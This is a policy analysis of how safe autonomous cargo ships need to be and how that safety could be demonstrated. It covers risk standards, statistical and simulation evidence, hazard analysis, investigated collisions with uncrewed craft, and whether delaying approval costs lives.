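A government could avoid much of this argument by requiring autonomous ships to be strictly safer for everyone. The public would then share in a change that mostly benefits owners, and the rule would leave some margin if developers' estimates were too optimistic. But "safer" doesn't specify by how much. A ship that is 1 per cent safer would comply, though nobody could measure the difference. Requiring a tenfold improvement would be easier to check but might keep useful ships in harbour, which could itself lead to deaths.

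The demand that autonomous ships match the best crews is close to Ogg's comparison with a bridge team that makes no mistakes. A victim's family can reasonably complain if software ran down a boat that any good officer would have seen, even if many bad officers would have missed it. Safety regulators don't usually let a new product have the same faults as the worst existing one.

It is hard to tell which crews are the best, because accidents are so rare that a perfect record proves very little. Bulk carriers sink about once in 7,000 ship-years, so a company with 50 ships and an average safety record has a 93 per cent chance of getting through ten years without losing one. A regulator who picked the companies with clean records would mostly pick ordinary ones. A standard based on the best crews makes more sense if it describes conduct, such as how early a good officer detects a small boat and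 how much room the officer gives it. Even so, an autonomous ship that matched the best conduct could fail in ways that no crew ever has, such as by losing its data link.

Removing crews would save the most lives on small ships. *The Impact of Autonomous Ships on Safety at Sea* (de Vos, Hekkenberg and Valdez Banda, 2021) estimates the effect of several scenarios and finds the greatest benefit for cargo ships shorter than 120 metres, which account for most of the recorded ship losses and deaths. Many of these ships trade along coasts, among fishing boats and yachts. A lenient safety standard may well save the most crew members in the same waters where it endangers the most bystanders.

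### Do people want machines to be safer than humans?

The best evidence on how much risk people will tolerate comes from cars. In a study published in 2019, Peng Liu and colleagues surveyed 499 people in China. They gave one group various death rates for self-driving cars and another group the same rates for human-driven cars, and asked whether the risk was acceptable. People accepted less risk from self-driving cars. The researchers estimated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for the public to tolerate them, and about 100 times as safe as traffic was then for half of the respondents to find them broadly acceptable. The charity Lloyd's Register Foundation polled people in 121 countries in 2021 for its World Risk Poll, and 65 per cent said they would not feel safe in a car driven by a computer, while 27 per cent said they would.

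There is much less evidence for ships. In a 2018 survey by the Nautilus Federation, a group of seafarers' unions, about 85 per cent of the maritime professionals who replied considered crewless, remotely controlled ships a threat to safety at sea. They know the sea better than car drivers know autonomous driving, but these ships might also take their jobs. The opinion of people in small boats matters most, and researchers seem hardly to have asked them how much risk they would accept.

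The results for cars don't apply neatly to ships. Someone asked about a self-driving car may imagine riding in it and giving up control for a more restful journey. A fisherman who meets an autonomous freighter isn't travelling on it and never controlled it. He might worry less, since he has always depended on strangers on the bridge, or more, because he gets nothing in return. But if he did want the fourfold to fivefold improvement in safety that Liu's respondents wanted, his demand would be 20 to 25 times stricter than the loosest reading of IMO's standard, which in the worked example lets the uncrewed ship be five times as dangerous to others as a crewed one.

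Society has good reason to hold machines to a higher standard than people. Menon and Alexander point out that people usually forgive an officer who makes a wrong decision in an emergency, because the officer had only seconds to think. An engineer makes the equivalent decision months earlier, at a desk and with colleagues to consult, so the public can fairly expect a better one.

Other reasons are weaker, including public distrust of algorithms. Experiments published in 2015 by the psychologist Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing each make the same mistake, even if the algorithm is more accurate overall. A regulator shouldn't let that reaction set the standard, because the deaths that autonomous ships would have prevented matter as much as the deaths that software causes. But it can't ignore the reaction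 entirely, because skippers who don't trust an autonomous ship may turn suddenly to avoid it and cause collisions.

### Disasters, fuel and wrecks

So far the calculations have treated ten accidents that each kill one person as equal to one accident that kills ten. IMO's guidelines do the same when they rank hazards. They add an index for severity to an index for frequency, and each step up on either index means a tenfold increase. By the formulas in Germany and IACS's proposal, an accident that kills one person every 100 ship-years scores 3 for severity and 4 for frequency, while an accident that kills 100 people every 10,000 ship-years scores 5 and 2, so both total 7.

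Many people think a single disaster is worse than the same number of deaths in separate accidents, because it can destroy families across a whole village in one night. Dutch rules for industrial plants have reflected this view by requiring that an accident with ten times as many deaths be one-hundredth as likely. There is also a reasonable case against it. Ten deaths in separate accidents are no less sad than ten in one, and a regulator who spends heavily on preventing disasters has less left to prevent the smaller, less noticed accidents that kill more people.

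A freighter without a crew can't lose 20 people when it sinks, but it can still hit a ferry. A faulty software update that reaches a whole fleet could also cause a kind of disaster that crews never could. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that such a fault kills 50 people before anyone stops the ships. That averages half a death a year, the same as the extra deaths from 1,000 crewless ships in the worked example, but in most decades the fault would kill no one. A regulator who looked only at the accident record would miss the risk. Germany and IACS want analysts to pay special attention to such events and to keep them in the ranking even without historical data.

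Pollution complicates the case for uncrewed ships. In slides for a 2022 seminar, the Norwegian researcher Ørnulf Rødseth suggested that "Total loss may be acceptable!" for an uncrewed ship, because nobody aboard would die, provided that the ship carries no harmful substances (Rodseth, 2022, *Who will be first*). A small electric ship carrying bricks might meet that condition, and a regulator could sensibly worry less about it sinking than about a crewed ship sinking. A tanker or a large container ship burning heavy fuel oil doesn't meet it.

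Rødseth also thinks that dangerous new fuels like hydrogen and ammonia may be better used on uncrewed ships. That would protect engineers from ammonia, a poisonous gas, in the confined space of an engine room. But the ships would still have to enter port and refuel. A leak there could reach dockers and nearby residents, and no engineer would be aboard to shut a valve by hand. As in the fishing ground example, the risk would move from workers who know about it to neighbours who may not.

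A spill can also harm fishermen by closing their fishing grounds. Germany and IACS count losses to fishing and tourism, along with cleanup costs, among the harms that a safety measure can prevent. Under IMO's loosest reading, a ship that killed fewer people but spilled more oil than a conventional ship might still qualify as equally safe. The Code rules this out in principle, because it aims to match conventional ships on environmental protection as well as safety.

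### Separate limits for separate groups

The standards work better together than they do alone. A fixed limit protects the individual fisherman, whose own risk may be high even when the average is low. The comparison with crewed ships is useful if the flag state makes it separately for people aboard, people on other vessels and people ashore. ALARP can then reduce the risk further, provided the owner can't use the crew's safety or the saved wages to justify putting others in greater danger. The ship in the worked example would fail until its owner paid for the cameras. It would then pass, with a total of 0.0005 expected deaths a year instead of 0.0025, and no group would be worse off.

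Such a rule might sometimes be too strict. If software doubled a risk of 1 in 10 million to people on yachts but saved several seafarers' lives, refusing the certificate would be foolish. A flag state could allow an increase in risk to people outside the ship as long as their total risk from shipping stayed in the negligible band, below 1 in a million a year. Above that level, it should ask the owner to remove the increase or show that the people affected have agreed to it.

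Numerical limits depend on estimates of risk, and for software these are poor. EMSA judged the probabilities so hard to predict that it left them out of its risk tool for autonomous ships. The tool rates how bad the worst outcome could be and how effective the ship's protections are. This is a sensible way to compare designs, but it can't show whether a fisherman's risk is 1 in 6,000 or 1 in 60,000. Until someone can estimate that risk, the limits are more useful for deciding how many autonomous ships to allow in one area, and how soon, than for approving a particular ship.

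Who should ask the fishermen is partly a legal question. The authority that certifies a ship may be on the other side of the world and isn't accountable to the people in the ship's path. When IMO adopted the Code, it urged governments to facilitate the operation of autonomous ships that comply with it, along with any additional safety measures needed "within their respective jurisdictions". But under the Law of the Sea convention, a coastal state can't impose its own rules on the design, manning or equipment of foreign ships passing through its territorial waters, unless those rules implement generally accepted international ones. It has far more power over ships that call at its ports, and it can set sea lanes to keep passing traffic away from a fishing ground. A state could therefore allow ships into its ports only if they follow a route that the local fishing association has accepted.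 Some members would still disagree, but the association could bargain for cameras, detours or compensation before the first ship arrived.

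## How could anyone show that an autonomous ship is safe enough?

A flag state that has chosen a standard still needs evidence that a particular ship meets it. Gezer and colleagues, who built the Kristiansund planner, list uncertainty about how to demonstrate safety among the obstacles to autonomous ships. Serious accidents are so rare that even a dangerous ship will usually go years without one, so the accident-free record an owner will probably point to is weak evidence of safety.

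### Counting ship-years

If accidents happen at random, at a steady rate of r per ship-year, the chance of having none in n ship-years is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn reaches about 3. So if a fleet has no accidents in n ship-years, its operator can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its true accident rate is below about 3/n.

The table applies this to three illustrative rates. The second is the rate for the crewed ship in the earlier example, which causes 0.0005 deaths a year among people outside it, assuming each fatal accident kills one person.

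| Rate the fleet has to match | Accident-free ship-years needed | With 20 ships | With 200 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| One serious accident per 100 ship-years | 300 | 15 years | 1.5 years |
| One fatal accident to others per 2,000 ship-years | 6,000 | 300 years | 30 years |
| Four times safer than the second row | 24,000 | 1,200 years | 120 years |

Failing this test also wouldn't show that a fleet is unsafe. A fleet as safe as the first benchmark has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 ship-years without a serious accident, and a fleet twice as safe has a 22 per cent chance. One accident raises the requirement to about 470 ship-years, and two raise it to about 630.

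A regulator doesn't have to demand 95 per cent confidence. One might start by thinking it equally likely that the software causes half as many fatal accidents as crewed ships do or twice as many. If 20 ships then sailed for ten years without a fatal accident, the regulator should raise the probability of the better case only from 50 to 54 per cent.

Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, report that 30 specialists from several industries also thought self-driving cars would need an enormous amount of time to cover enough miles for a comparison with human drivers. The problem is worse for ships, because there are far fewer of them.

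### Software updates

The calculation assumes that the ship stays the same, but developers change navigation software often. If a company with 20 ships updates them every month, each version runs for less than two ship-years before the next replaces it. Taken alone, a month without a serious accident rules out only rates above about 1.8 per ship per year, which is 180 times the first benchmark in the table.

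Restarting the count after every update would be too strict. A new colour scheme on the operator's screen doesn't invalidate what the owner has learned about collision avoidance, but retraining the camera network might. Under the MASS Code, a ship should have an additional survey after major changes, which may include updates that could affect the compatibility, security or stability of its software. A surveyor can check that the new version works, but it won't yet have the old version's experience at sea.

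After a collision, a company will be tempted to say that it has fixed the fault and that the accident involved a software version no longer in use, while still advertising the accident-free years that earlier versions sailed. A flag state should count both the accidents and the accident-free years of earlier versions, or neither.

### Simulated encounters

Software can be tested on encounters between ships much faster in simulation than at sea. If a ship passes 1,000 vessels a year closely enough to risk a collision, one fatal collision per 2,000 ship-years is one per 2 million encounters. The software would need to complete about 6 million encounters without a fatal collision to show that it was at least as safe. If each took one second to simulate, a hundred processors would finish in about 17 hours.

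The weakness of this method is that the simulator may leave out situations that occur at sea. Suppose one real encounter in a million involves something the simulator's designers never included, such as a half-sunken raft with people on it, and the software runs it down every time. The true rate of fatal collisions would be twice the benchmark, even after a perfect score in 6 million simulated encounters. More runs wouldn't help, because the raft would be missing from those too.

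Simulators also need a model of how other vessels behave. A simulation where every skipper sees the autonomous ship and follows the collision rules is too easy a test. Simulation is more useful for finding encounters that the software fails to handle, so that engineers can fix it, than for certifying that no such encounters exist.

Calculated risk has a similar limit. The risk index in the Kristiansund planner can only compare places with each other, so a regulator can't use it as an absolute measure of risk. Gezer and colleagues add that its probabilities express a degree of belief based on expert judgement, and that the model doesn't represent the uncertainty in those judgements.

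#### Comparing the software with officers

Assessors could also use recorded or simulated encounters to compare behaviour instead of accidents. They could give the software the starting positions from several thousand real encounters, then compare how early it and the officers acted and how much room they left. Thieme and colleagues report that regulators of automated lane-keeping in cars already use a model of a competent and careful driver in this way. They add that such a model is easier to write for the highly trained operators of a nuclear power station than for drivers, who vary with age, experience and country. Watch officers probably fall somewhere between the two.

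Developers can also run the software on a crewed ship while the officer steers, and record what the software would have done. A thousand ships doing this would collect 6,000 ship-years in six years. The method is good at exposing missed detections, since the software's detections can be checked against what the officer saw and the other ship's transmitted position. It is worse at testing manoeuvres, because when the software would have turned differently from the officer, nobody knows how the other vessel would have responded.

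### Trials and service in 2025 and 2026

Trials at sea test things that simulators simplify, such as wet cameras, slow rudders and unpredictable skippers. The IMO recommends running simulations or model tests beforehand. Arnaoot proposes starting with small craft in controlled waters and progressing to international voyages. This limits the harm an early mistake can do, but some of the evidence won't transfer to large ships, because a loaded bulk carrier can't stop within a few lengths as a small boat can.

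Trials are also short. The two research vessels that met twenty times without a collision, described earlier, gave a result that rules out only failure rates above about 15 per cent. Companies have reported longer runs:

- In 2022 the Japanese container ship *Suzaku* made a return voyage from Tokyo Bay lasting about 40 hours. Orca AI, which supplied the lookout equipment, said the ship sailed autonomously 99 per cent of the time.
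- In 2025 the Korean shipbuilder Samsung Heavy Industries said that its software had taken a container ship about 10,000 kilometres across the Pacific, from Oakland to Kaohsiung, without the crew intervening.

Both ships had crews aboard, and both figures come from firms that sell the equipment. The Pacific crossing lasted about two weeks, or 0.04 ship-years, so even an accident-free trip rules out only rates above about 75 accidents a year. One per cent of *Suzaku*'s 40 hours is 24 minutes. Those minutes matter more than the other 39 hours, since a person may have taken over for berthing, a faulty sensor or a ship that the software hadn't seen.

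There is no common, independent count of hours, interventions and incidents for autonomous cargo ships in 2025 or 2026. The IMO has not yet agreed on the template that governments and operators would use to report them. Until it does, outsiders can't tell how often a person stepped in on a voyage described as autonomous, unless the owner discloses it. A useful report would list the hours in each mode, the number of encounters, every takeover and the reason for it, every entry into a fallback state, and the software version.

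### Near misses and takeovers

Near misses happen much more often than accidents, so comparing the near misses of crewed and autonomous ships takes less time. If each crewed ship on a route passes within half a mile of another vessel ten times a year, 20 ships should record about 200 close passes in a year, give or take 28. An autonomous fleet of the same size with 260 would clearly be doing worse, and the flag state would know after one year instead of fifteen.

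Counting near misses works only if close passes lead to collisions about as often for software as for people, and they may not. An officer who misjudges distances will have many near misses before a collision, but software could pass every vessel it detects at two miles and still run over the one boat in 10,000 that it doesn't detect. Its near-miss record would be excellent until the collision, and the ship's own logs wouldn't show the boats it narrowly missed without detecting them. Assessors should therefore count close passes from shore radar or other vessels' reports as well as from the ship's logs.

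The number of operator takeovers is just as easy to misread. A cautious operator who steps in early takes over more often than a careless one, and an owner who advertises a low number gives operators a reason to wait. Replaying each takeover in a simulator helps show whether the software would have coped.

Voluntary reports give details that counts leave out, though they can't supply a rate. CHIRP's *Near miss between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a large number* of yachts comes from a confidential reporting programme for mariners. An uncrewed craft and its support vessel had just left a fuelling jetty when sailing boats entering the harbour surrounded them, and neither had room to manoeuvre. SuperyachtNews' *CHIRP Report* describes an uncrewed survey vessel that capsized on its way home. The marine team had worried about the weather, but commercial pressure kept the vessel at sea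 beyond its planned limits. Its design may have been adequate within those limits, but no test before certification can show whether a company will bring its ship home when the forecast changes.

### Two collisions that officials investigated

Official investigators have examined at least two collisions between crewed vessels and uncrewed craft. Both uncrewed craft were less than five metres long, so they don't represent cargo ships well, but the investigations show what kinds of evidence were missing.

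#### Lake Erie, August 2024

The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* describes how a 45-foot motorboat doing about 20 knots hit an uncrewed research craft off Monroe, Michigan, an hour before sunset. The craft, a SeaTrac SP-48 owned by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, stood a foot out of the water in three-foot waves. Its pilot was working from home, with the craft's navigation cameras and video recording switched off. The motorboat's operator had six decades of boating experience. His radar and tracking receiver were off, which is legal on a boat that size. The impact threw him to the deck and injured him slightly.

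The craft was in a mode that brought it back to set points if it drifted more than 150 feet from its position. The mode did nothing to avoid other boats, so somebody needed to keep a lookout. According to Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found the pilot's passive monitoring insufficient in an area that pleasure boats use. It recommended that NOAA match the monitoring to what the craft can do by itself.

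Of the six recommendations the NTSB issued in October 2026, the most useful for certification is that NOAA should test whether people on the vessels typically found in an area can detect its craft. A developer who tests only what the software can detect would not learn this. The NTSB also found that no industry-wide standards had specifically covered visibility, collision avoidance or navigational safety for such craft in US inland and territorial waters, and it recommended that the Coast Guard write some. NOAA (2024) recorded that, after the collision, the Coast Guard was requesting details of the craft's lighting and collision-avoidance system, which an approval process would have collected before launch.

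#### Greater Gabbard wind farm, September 2025

Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch has finished investigating a second collision but has not yet published the causes. Its *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) says that the crew transfer vessel *Iceni Legend*, with six people aboard, was heading for a turbine 25 miles off Felixstowe when it collided with *X18*, an uncrewed craft carrying out an underwater survey. Nobody was hurt. *Iceni Legend* took in water through its bow but reached port unaided, while *X18* sank. The sky was clear, the swell was half a metre, and the sun was low.

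CHIRP's *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel* describes how a transfer vessel, steaming into the sun's reflection near a wind farm, didn't see a low-lying craft, which sank at once. This is probably the same collision, so it could be counted twice in accident totals.

*X18* is still on the seabed, and so is any recording that existed only on board. The Code's provision that data should survive an accident is meant for such cases, but *X18*, at 840 kilograms, was far below the Code's minimum size. If IMO's data collection follows the same minimum, it will miss most of the crewless vessels now at sea.

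Nobody can calculate a collision rate from these two incidents without knowing how many hours such craft spend at sea. Investigations also take time. The NTSB issued its recommendations 26 months after the collision. If a ship's software were updated monthly, the findings would concern a version 26 updates old.

### Looking for hazards before they happen

Hazard analysis starts from a ship's design instead of its safety record. The IMO refers applicants to several methods, including System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts using older methods mostly look for parts that might break. In STPA, they treat an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works as intended.

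The method has four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls the ship and what information each controller receives, list the ways in which a control action could be unsafe, and work out how each could happen.

Take the container ship from the first section, with an operator ashore steering it past a fishing ground when the link fails. The loss is a drowned fishing crew, and the hazard is the ship coming too close to a boat. The control action is the ship's switch to its fallback state, in which it slows down and holds position. It can be unsafe in four ways:

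- The ship doesn't switch at all, and keeps following the last order it received into the fishing boats.
- The ship switches when it shouldn't, and slows down just ahead of a vessel that is overtaking it.
- The ship switches too late. If it waits five minutes for the link to return, at 12 knots it covers a mile with nobody steering.
- The ship leaves the fallback state too soon, because the link flickers back for a few seconds and the software returns control to an operator who hasn't yet seen a fresh picture.

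In the last step, the analysts look for causes. In the first case, the ship might test the link by listening for a regular signal from shore, which still arrives after the pictures going the other way have frozen. The ship then operates as if the operator were steering, but the operator sees an empty sea because the picture is four minutes old. The signal, the screen and the fallback software would each pass their own tests. The analysts can now require the ship to treat the link as lost unless the operator's console confirms that it has received a recent picture. Engineers can test this at sea by freezing the pictures on purpose.

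STPA is good at finding problems like this before an accident. It doesn't estimate how often they will happen, so it can't show that an autonomous ship is as safe as a crewed one. It also depends on what the analysts can imagine going wrong. Thieme and colleagues relay an earlier workshop's observation that technical specialists are "by nature optimistic", which is a reason to include fishermen among the analysts.

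### EMSA's tool and independent layers

IMO also names EMSA's Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), described in the previous section, which rates outcomes and protections without using probabilities. Analysts list each function and who or what performs it, and ask how it could go wrong. They judge the protections mainly by how many are independent, then use a matrix to check whether the protection is enough for the worst outcome.

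Losing the link could, at worst, kill several people, so the ship needs strong protection against it. The designers may offer a second satellite link, the fallback state, and an emergency stop that works without the navigation software. If both links depend on one antenna mast or one power supply, the analysts should count them as a single protection.

Under the MASS Code, too, protective measures should consist mainly of "independent mitigation layers", in numbers proportional to the risk, and designers should consider events that affect several systems at once as well as single failures. Such events matter because they make it much more likely that protections will fail together. If two independent protections each fail once in 100 times, they fail together once in 10,000 times. If a tenth of those failures come from a shared cause, such as heavy rain that blinds the cameras and the laser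 scanner, they fail together about once in 900 times.

In Arnaoot's design, a second, simpler controller watches the main one and cuts its power if it stops sending data or gives a dangerous order, then takes the ship to a safe point. Engineers can update the second controller only by plugging into it, so a hacker who gets into the main controller remotely can't alter both. This is sensible, but if both controllers rely on the same radar, neither will detect a boat that the radar misses.

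Counting layers also doesn't prove that any of them works. Thieme and colleagues describe how, in 2022, more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped in a San Francisco street and blocked it for a couple of hours, though they were operating within their approved conditions. Stopping was supposed to be the safe response. A ship that holds position in a narrow channel could cause more harm than a blockage, so the fallback state needs its own trials in the places where the ship is likely to use it.

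### Five steps to a certificate

IMO combines these kinds of evidence in an approval process with five steps:

| Step | What the applicant provides |
|---|---|
| Preliminary design development | A description of the operation, an outline design and a first risk assessment |
| Preliminary design approval | A full risk assessment, the division of tasks between people and machines, a list of departures from existing rules, and a test plan |
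| Testing and simulation | Procedures before each test and reports afterwards |
| Final approval | The final design, test results linked to the plan, and a statement that the ship complies |
| Operation | A new assessment of whatever changes |

The steps may overlap, and applicants are expected to revise the documents as they learn. The test plan is the most valuable document. It should cover wrong and unexpected inputs, the system's reaction to faults, and its fallback states, and remote operators should take part in realistic tests before the ship is certified. The last step can involve much more than software. IMO gives the example of a remote operations centre approved for one ship. Adding a second ship may mean re-examining the assumptions behind that approval.

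A ship may begin operating during the third step under the provisional certificate mentioned in the first section. Its individual systems must already have passed their tests, and the flag state must have accepted any simulation results. The Code sets no maximum length or area for the trial. IMO also expects extra protection during trials, such as a mode of operation different from the final one. In practice that will often mean an officer on the bridge. This is a sound precaution, but the trial then tests the software and the officer together, while the owner wants approval for the software alone.

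### What is left to the flag state

The Code sets no pass mark, such as a minimum number of hours sailed or encounters handled, or a maximum number of takeovers. The applicant and the flag state agree on the criteria, and the flag state decides what expertise the risk assessors need. The flag state may also accept a different approval process. IMO mentions independent verification of the tests but doesn't require it. If an owner moves a ship to another flag, the certificate lapses and the new flag state should be "fully satisfied" before issuing its own, which makes it harder to get approval in a lenient country and then move to a respected one.

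A single worldwide pass mark would be hard to write because a survey craft, a harbour tug and an ore carrier need different tests. In the IMarEST article, Liam Talbot defends the Code's flexible goals for this reason, but he says they leave engineers to work out exactly where the operating limits lie, how a ship detects that it is approaching them, and what evidence shows that its fallback behaviour stays safe. He warns that assurance will fragment if every supplier, classification society and regulator answers these questions differently, and he wants a common method that traces each requirement to the evidence for it and to whoever accepts that evidence.

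Fragmentation would also make the statistics worse. Fifteen owners with 20 ships each, all running the same software, could together reach 6,000 ship-years in 20 years, while one owner alone would need 300 years. To combine their records, they would have to report the same things in the same way, tell each other about every software update, and let an outsider check the figures. Flag states could require this now as a condition of the certificate, without waiting for IMO's template.

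## Can safety requirements be so strict that they cost lives?

A flag state that won't certify an autonomous ship without strong evidence of safety may wait decades, while crewed ships go on colliding and sinking. If the autonomous ship would have been even slightly safer, some of the people who die during the wait would have lived. Nobody counts these deaths, because nobody can tell which ones a different ship would have prevented. This gives officials a reason to be too cautious, since they will read in the newspaper the names of people killed by a dangerous ship they approved, but not the names of people who died because they refused a safe one.

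Since the 1970s, economists have complained that overly strict drug regulators cause deaths by delaying new drugs, but a delay causes deaths only if the delayed product would have saved lives. In the early 1960s an American official, Frances Kelsey, held up the sedative thalidomide because she wanted better evidence, and the delay spared the United States most of the birth defects that the drug caused elsewhere.

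### RAND's model of waiting

The argument is best known from work on cars. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, proposes allowing autonomous cars once they are safer than the average driver. A year later, RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves built a model to estimate how many lives could be lost by waiting for safer cars.

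*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that estimates yearly road deaths with and without autonomous cars. The user enters assumptions about how much people will drive, how safe ordinary cars will become, when autonomous cars will arrive, how quickly they will spread and improve, and whether owners can upgrade old ones. The model doesn't predict any of these inputs.

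RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of its 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10 per cent safer than human drivers go on sale in the United States in 2020. They become about 90 per cent safer by 2035, cover 80 per cent of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People adopt them faster, within 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

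In their main report, *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves compared allowing self-driving cars on the road when they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. Waiting never saved more lives in the long run in any scenario they tested, and in the worst case it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Most of the additional deaths come in later years. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* puts the difference at thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

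Kalra and Groves's comparison of early and delayed use of self-driving cars depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the early cars are always at least 10 per cent safer than the average driver, so the comparison can't show what happens if a regulator wrongly believes this. The second is that cars improve mainly through wide use. Kalra and Groves found that waiting does about as well as early use if the cars improve quickly without wide use, but they thought this implausible.

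RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a self-driving car company, and said he had no influence on the work. Her conclusion was more moderate than the report's title. She thought the right threshold probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a public backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry.

### Thirty years of deaths at sea

Suppose a certain type of crewed ship kills 100 people a year, and a regulator is planning for the next 30 years. Today's navigation software would cut these deaths by 10 per cent, and in ten years a better version will cut them by 60 per cent. Every ship adopts the software as soon as the regulator allows it.

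| What happens | Lives saved, years 1–10 | Lives saved, years 11–30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator admits the software now | 100 | 1,200 | 1,300 |
| Regulator waits, and the better version arrives on time | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Regulator waits, and the better version comes ten years late | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Regulator admits the software now, but it is really 20 per cent worse than crews | −200 | 1,200 | 1,000 |

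Waiting leads to 100 additional deaths if engineers can produce the better version without putting the early one into service. If they need ten years of service experience first, it leads to 700, because the better version is delayed too.

The regulator doesn't know for certain that the early software is better than a crew. When the software's progress doesn't depend on its use, allowing it early saves 100 lives if it is better and loses 200 if it is 20 per cent worse. If p is the probability that it is better, early adoption saves lives on average only if 100p is greater than 200(1 − p), which means that p must exceed two thirds. A regulator who is 60 per cent sure that the software is better should therefore wait.

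When progress does depend on use, even software known to be 20 per cent worse than crews would save 1,000 lives if ships used it at once, against 600 if they waited. A one-in-three chance that progress depends on use is enough to reduce the expected saving from waiting to 1,000 lives, the same as from adopting the worse software at once. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to insist that they can learn only from ships in service, and regulators should be suspicious of that claim.

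They can learn a good deal without it by running the software silently on crewed ships, as described earlier, so the better version should arrive much less than ten years late.

#### Ships last a long time

Owners won't all switch at once, because a ship ordered in 2026 may still be in service well into the 2050s (Morgan, 2026, *IMO Adopts MASS Code*). So suppose instead that the share of ships with the software rises evenly from zero to 100 per cent over 30 years, and that owners upgrade the older ships when the better version arrives.

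In that case, admitting the software now saves about 817 lives, but only 17 of them in the first decade, because few ships have it that early. If the regulator waits ten years and the software then spreads at the same slow rate, the total is 400. Waiting therefore results in about 417 more deaths, nearly all of them after the ten years are over.

But most of those people die because owners spent ten years building ships without the equipment, not because an officer stayed on the bridge. If new ships carried the sensors and controls from the start, and the regulator let the software take over in year 11, this would save 800 lives, and only 17 people would die because of the wait. A flag state worried about deaths from delay could therefore press owners to build ships that are ready for the software long before it allows an empty bridge.

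Lower wage costs could also reduce the benefit. If they led owners to run 12 per cent more voyages, software that made each voyage 10 per cent safer would leave total deaths slightly higher than before.

### What robotaxis have shown since

Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020, but Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened a robotaxi service in Phoenix that year and expanded city by city. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from an institute funded by American car insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same areas and years.

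Comparing the crash rates was difficult because Waymo had to report even scratches, while human drivers often don't report real crashes. The researchers read every Waymo report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 per cent lower than the human rate of 4.06.

The judgements are subjective, and the comparison leaves out freeways. Nearly half the Waymo crashes happened on streets with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, against 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes, so the Waymo cars may have driven on easier streets. About half of the cars were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Nobody died, but human drivers would have been expected to have only about one fatal crash over the same distance, with a one-in-three chance of having none.

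Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver and had about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, 95 per cent fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. The company has an interest in the figure, but it publishes a list of the crashes it counted so that others can check. If regulators had kept these cars off the road until they were perfect, dozens more people would probably have been badly hurt, which supports RAND's argument.

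The same record is evidence against RAND's assumption about wide use. Waymo reached a crash rate about a third of the human rate within 50 million miles, roughly the distance Americans drive in eight minutes. Teoh and colleagues also cite a 2017 study that found a crash rate 64 per cent lower than the human rate for Google's earlier test cars, which still had people in the driver's seat. So at least one company made large improvements through supervised tests and a small service, before its cars were common anywhere. It is hard to tell whether others did, because Waymo's competitors publish few or no mileage figures.

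### One fault on every ship

A weakness in navigation software affects every ship that runs it. A mild example from cars came in November 2026, when California barred Waymo's vehicles from its freeways after they had driven into closed lanes where people were working. The company then stopped using freeways throughout the United States, according to the Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. Waymo said that nobody had been hurt in the closed lanes.

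The trouble arose on the kind of road that Teoh and colleagues had left out of their comparison. A ship with a perfect record on the open ocean could have similar trouble when it first crosses a fishing ground.

Updates don't always fix a fault, either. Waymo's cars had been passing school buses while their red lights were flashing, which is illegal because children may be crossing. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had corrected the software on every car. The company says it has received no citations since March 2026. Still, a forecast that software will go from 10 to 60 per cent safer in ten years depends on most corrections working.

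In the 30-year example, a fault that killed 100 people before anyone stopped the ships would offset all the lives the early version had saved in its first decade. A one-in-five chance of such a fault would, on average, offset a fifth of them. Nobody knows the actual probability, because the accident records of crewed ships contain nothing like this kind of fault.

Withdrawing faulty software is also harder at sea. Waymo could leave the freeways within days because its cars could use other streets or park. A crewless ship in mid-ocean still has to reach a port, and an owner who has dismissed the officers and removed the cabins can't put a crew back within a week. If one developer's program steered most of the world's cargo ships, a government might hesitate to stop them even after a serious accident, because they would be carrying its country's food and fuel.

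Regulators can limit the damage by having owners install a new version on a few ships first, and by capping the share of traffic that any one version may steer. Both precautions delay some of the benefit. If only half the ships in the example adopted the early software in its first year, five fewer people would be saved. Accepting that loss seems reasonable to protect against a fault that could kill a hundred.

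### After an early disaster

The backlash Kalra fears could reverse the result in this example. Suppose the early software is 10 per cent safer and saves 100 lives in ten years, but a notorious collision then leads governments to ban autonomous ships just as the better version is ready. That version would save 60 lives a year, so a 20-month ban would cancel the gain from starting early. If the ban would last ten years, more than a one-in-six chance of it would make waiting the better choice.

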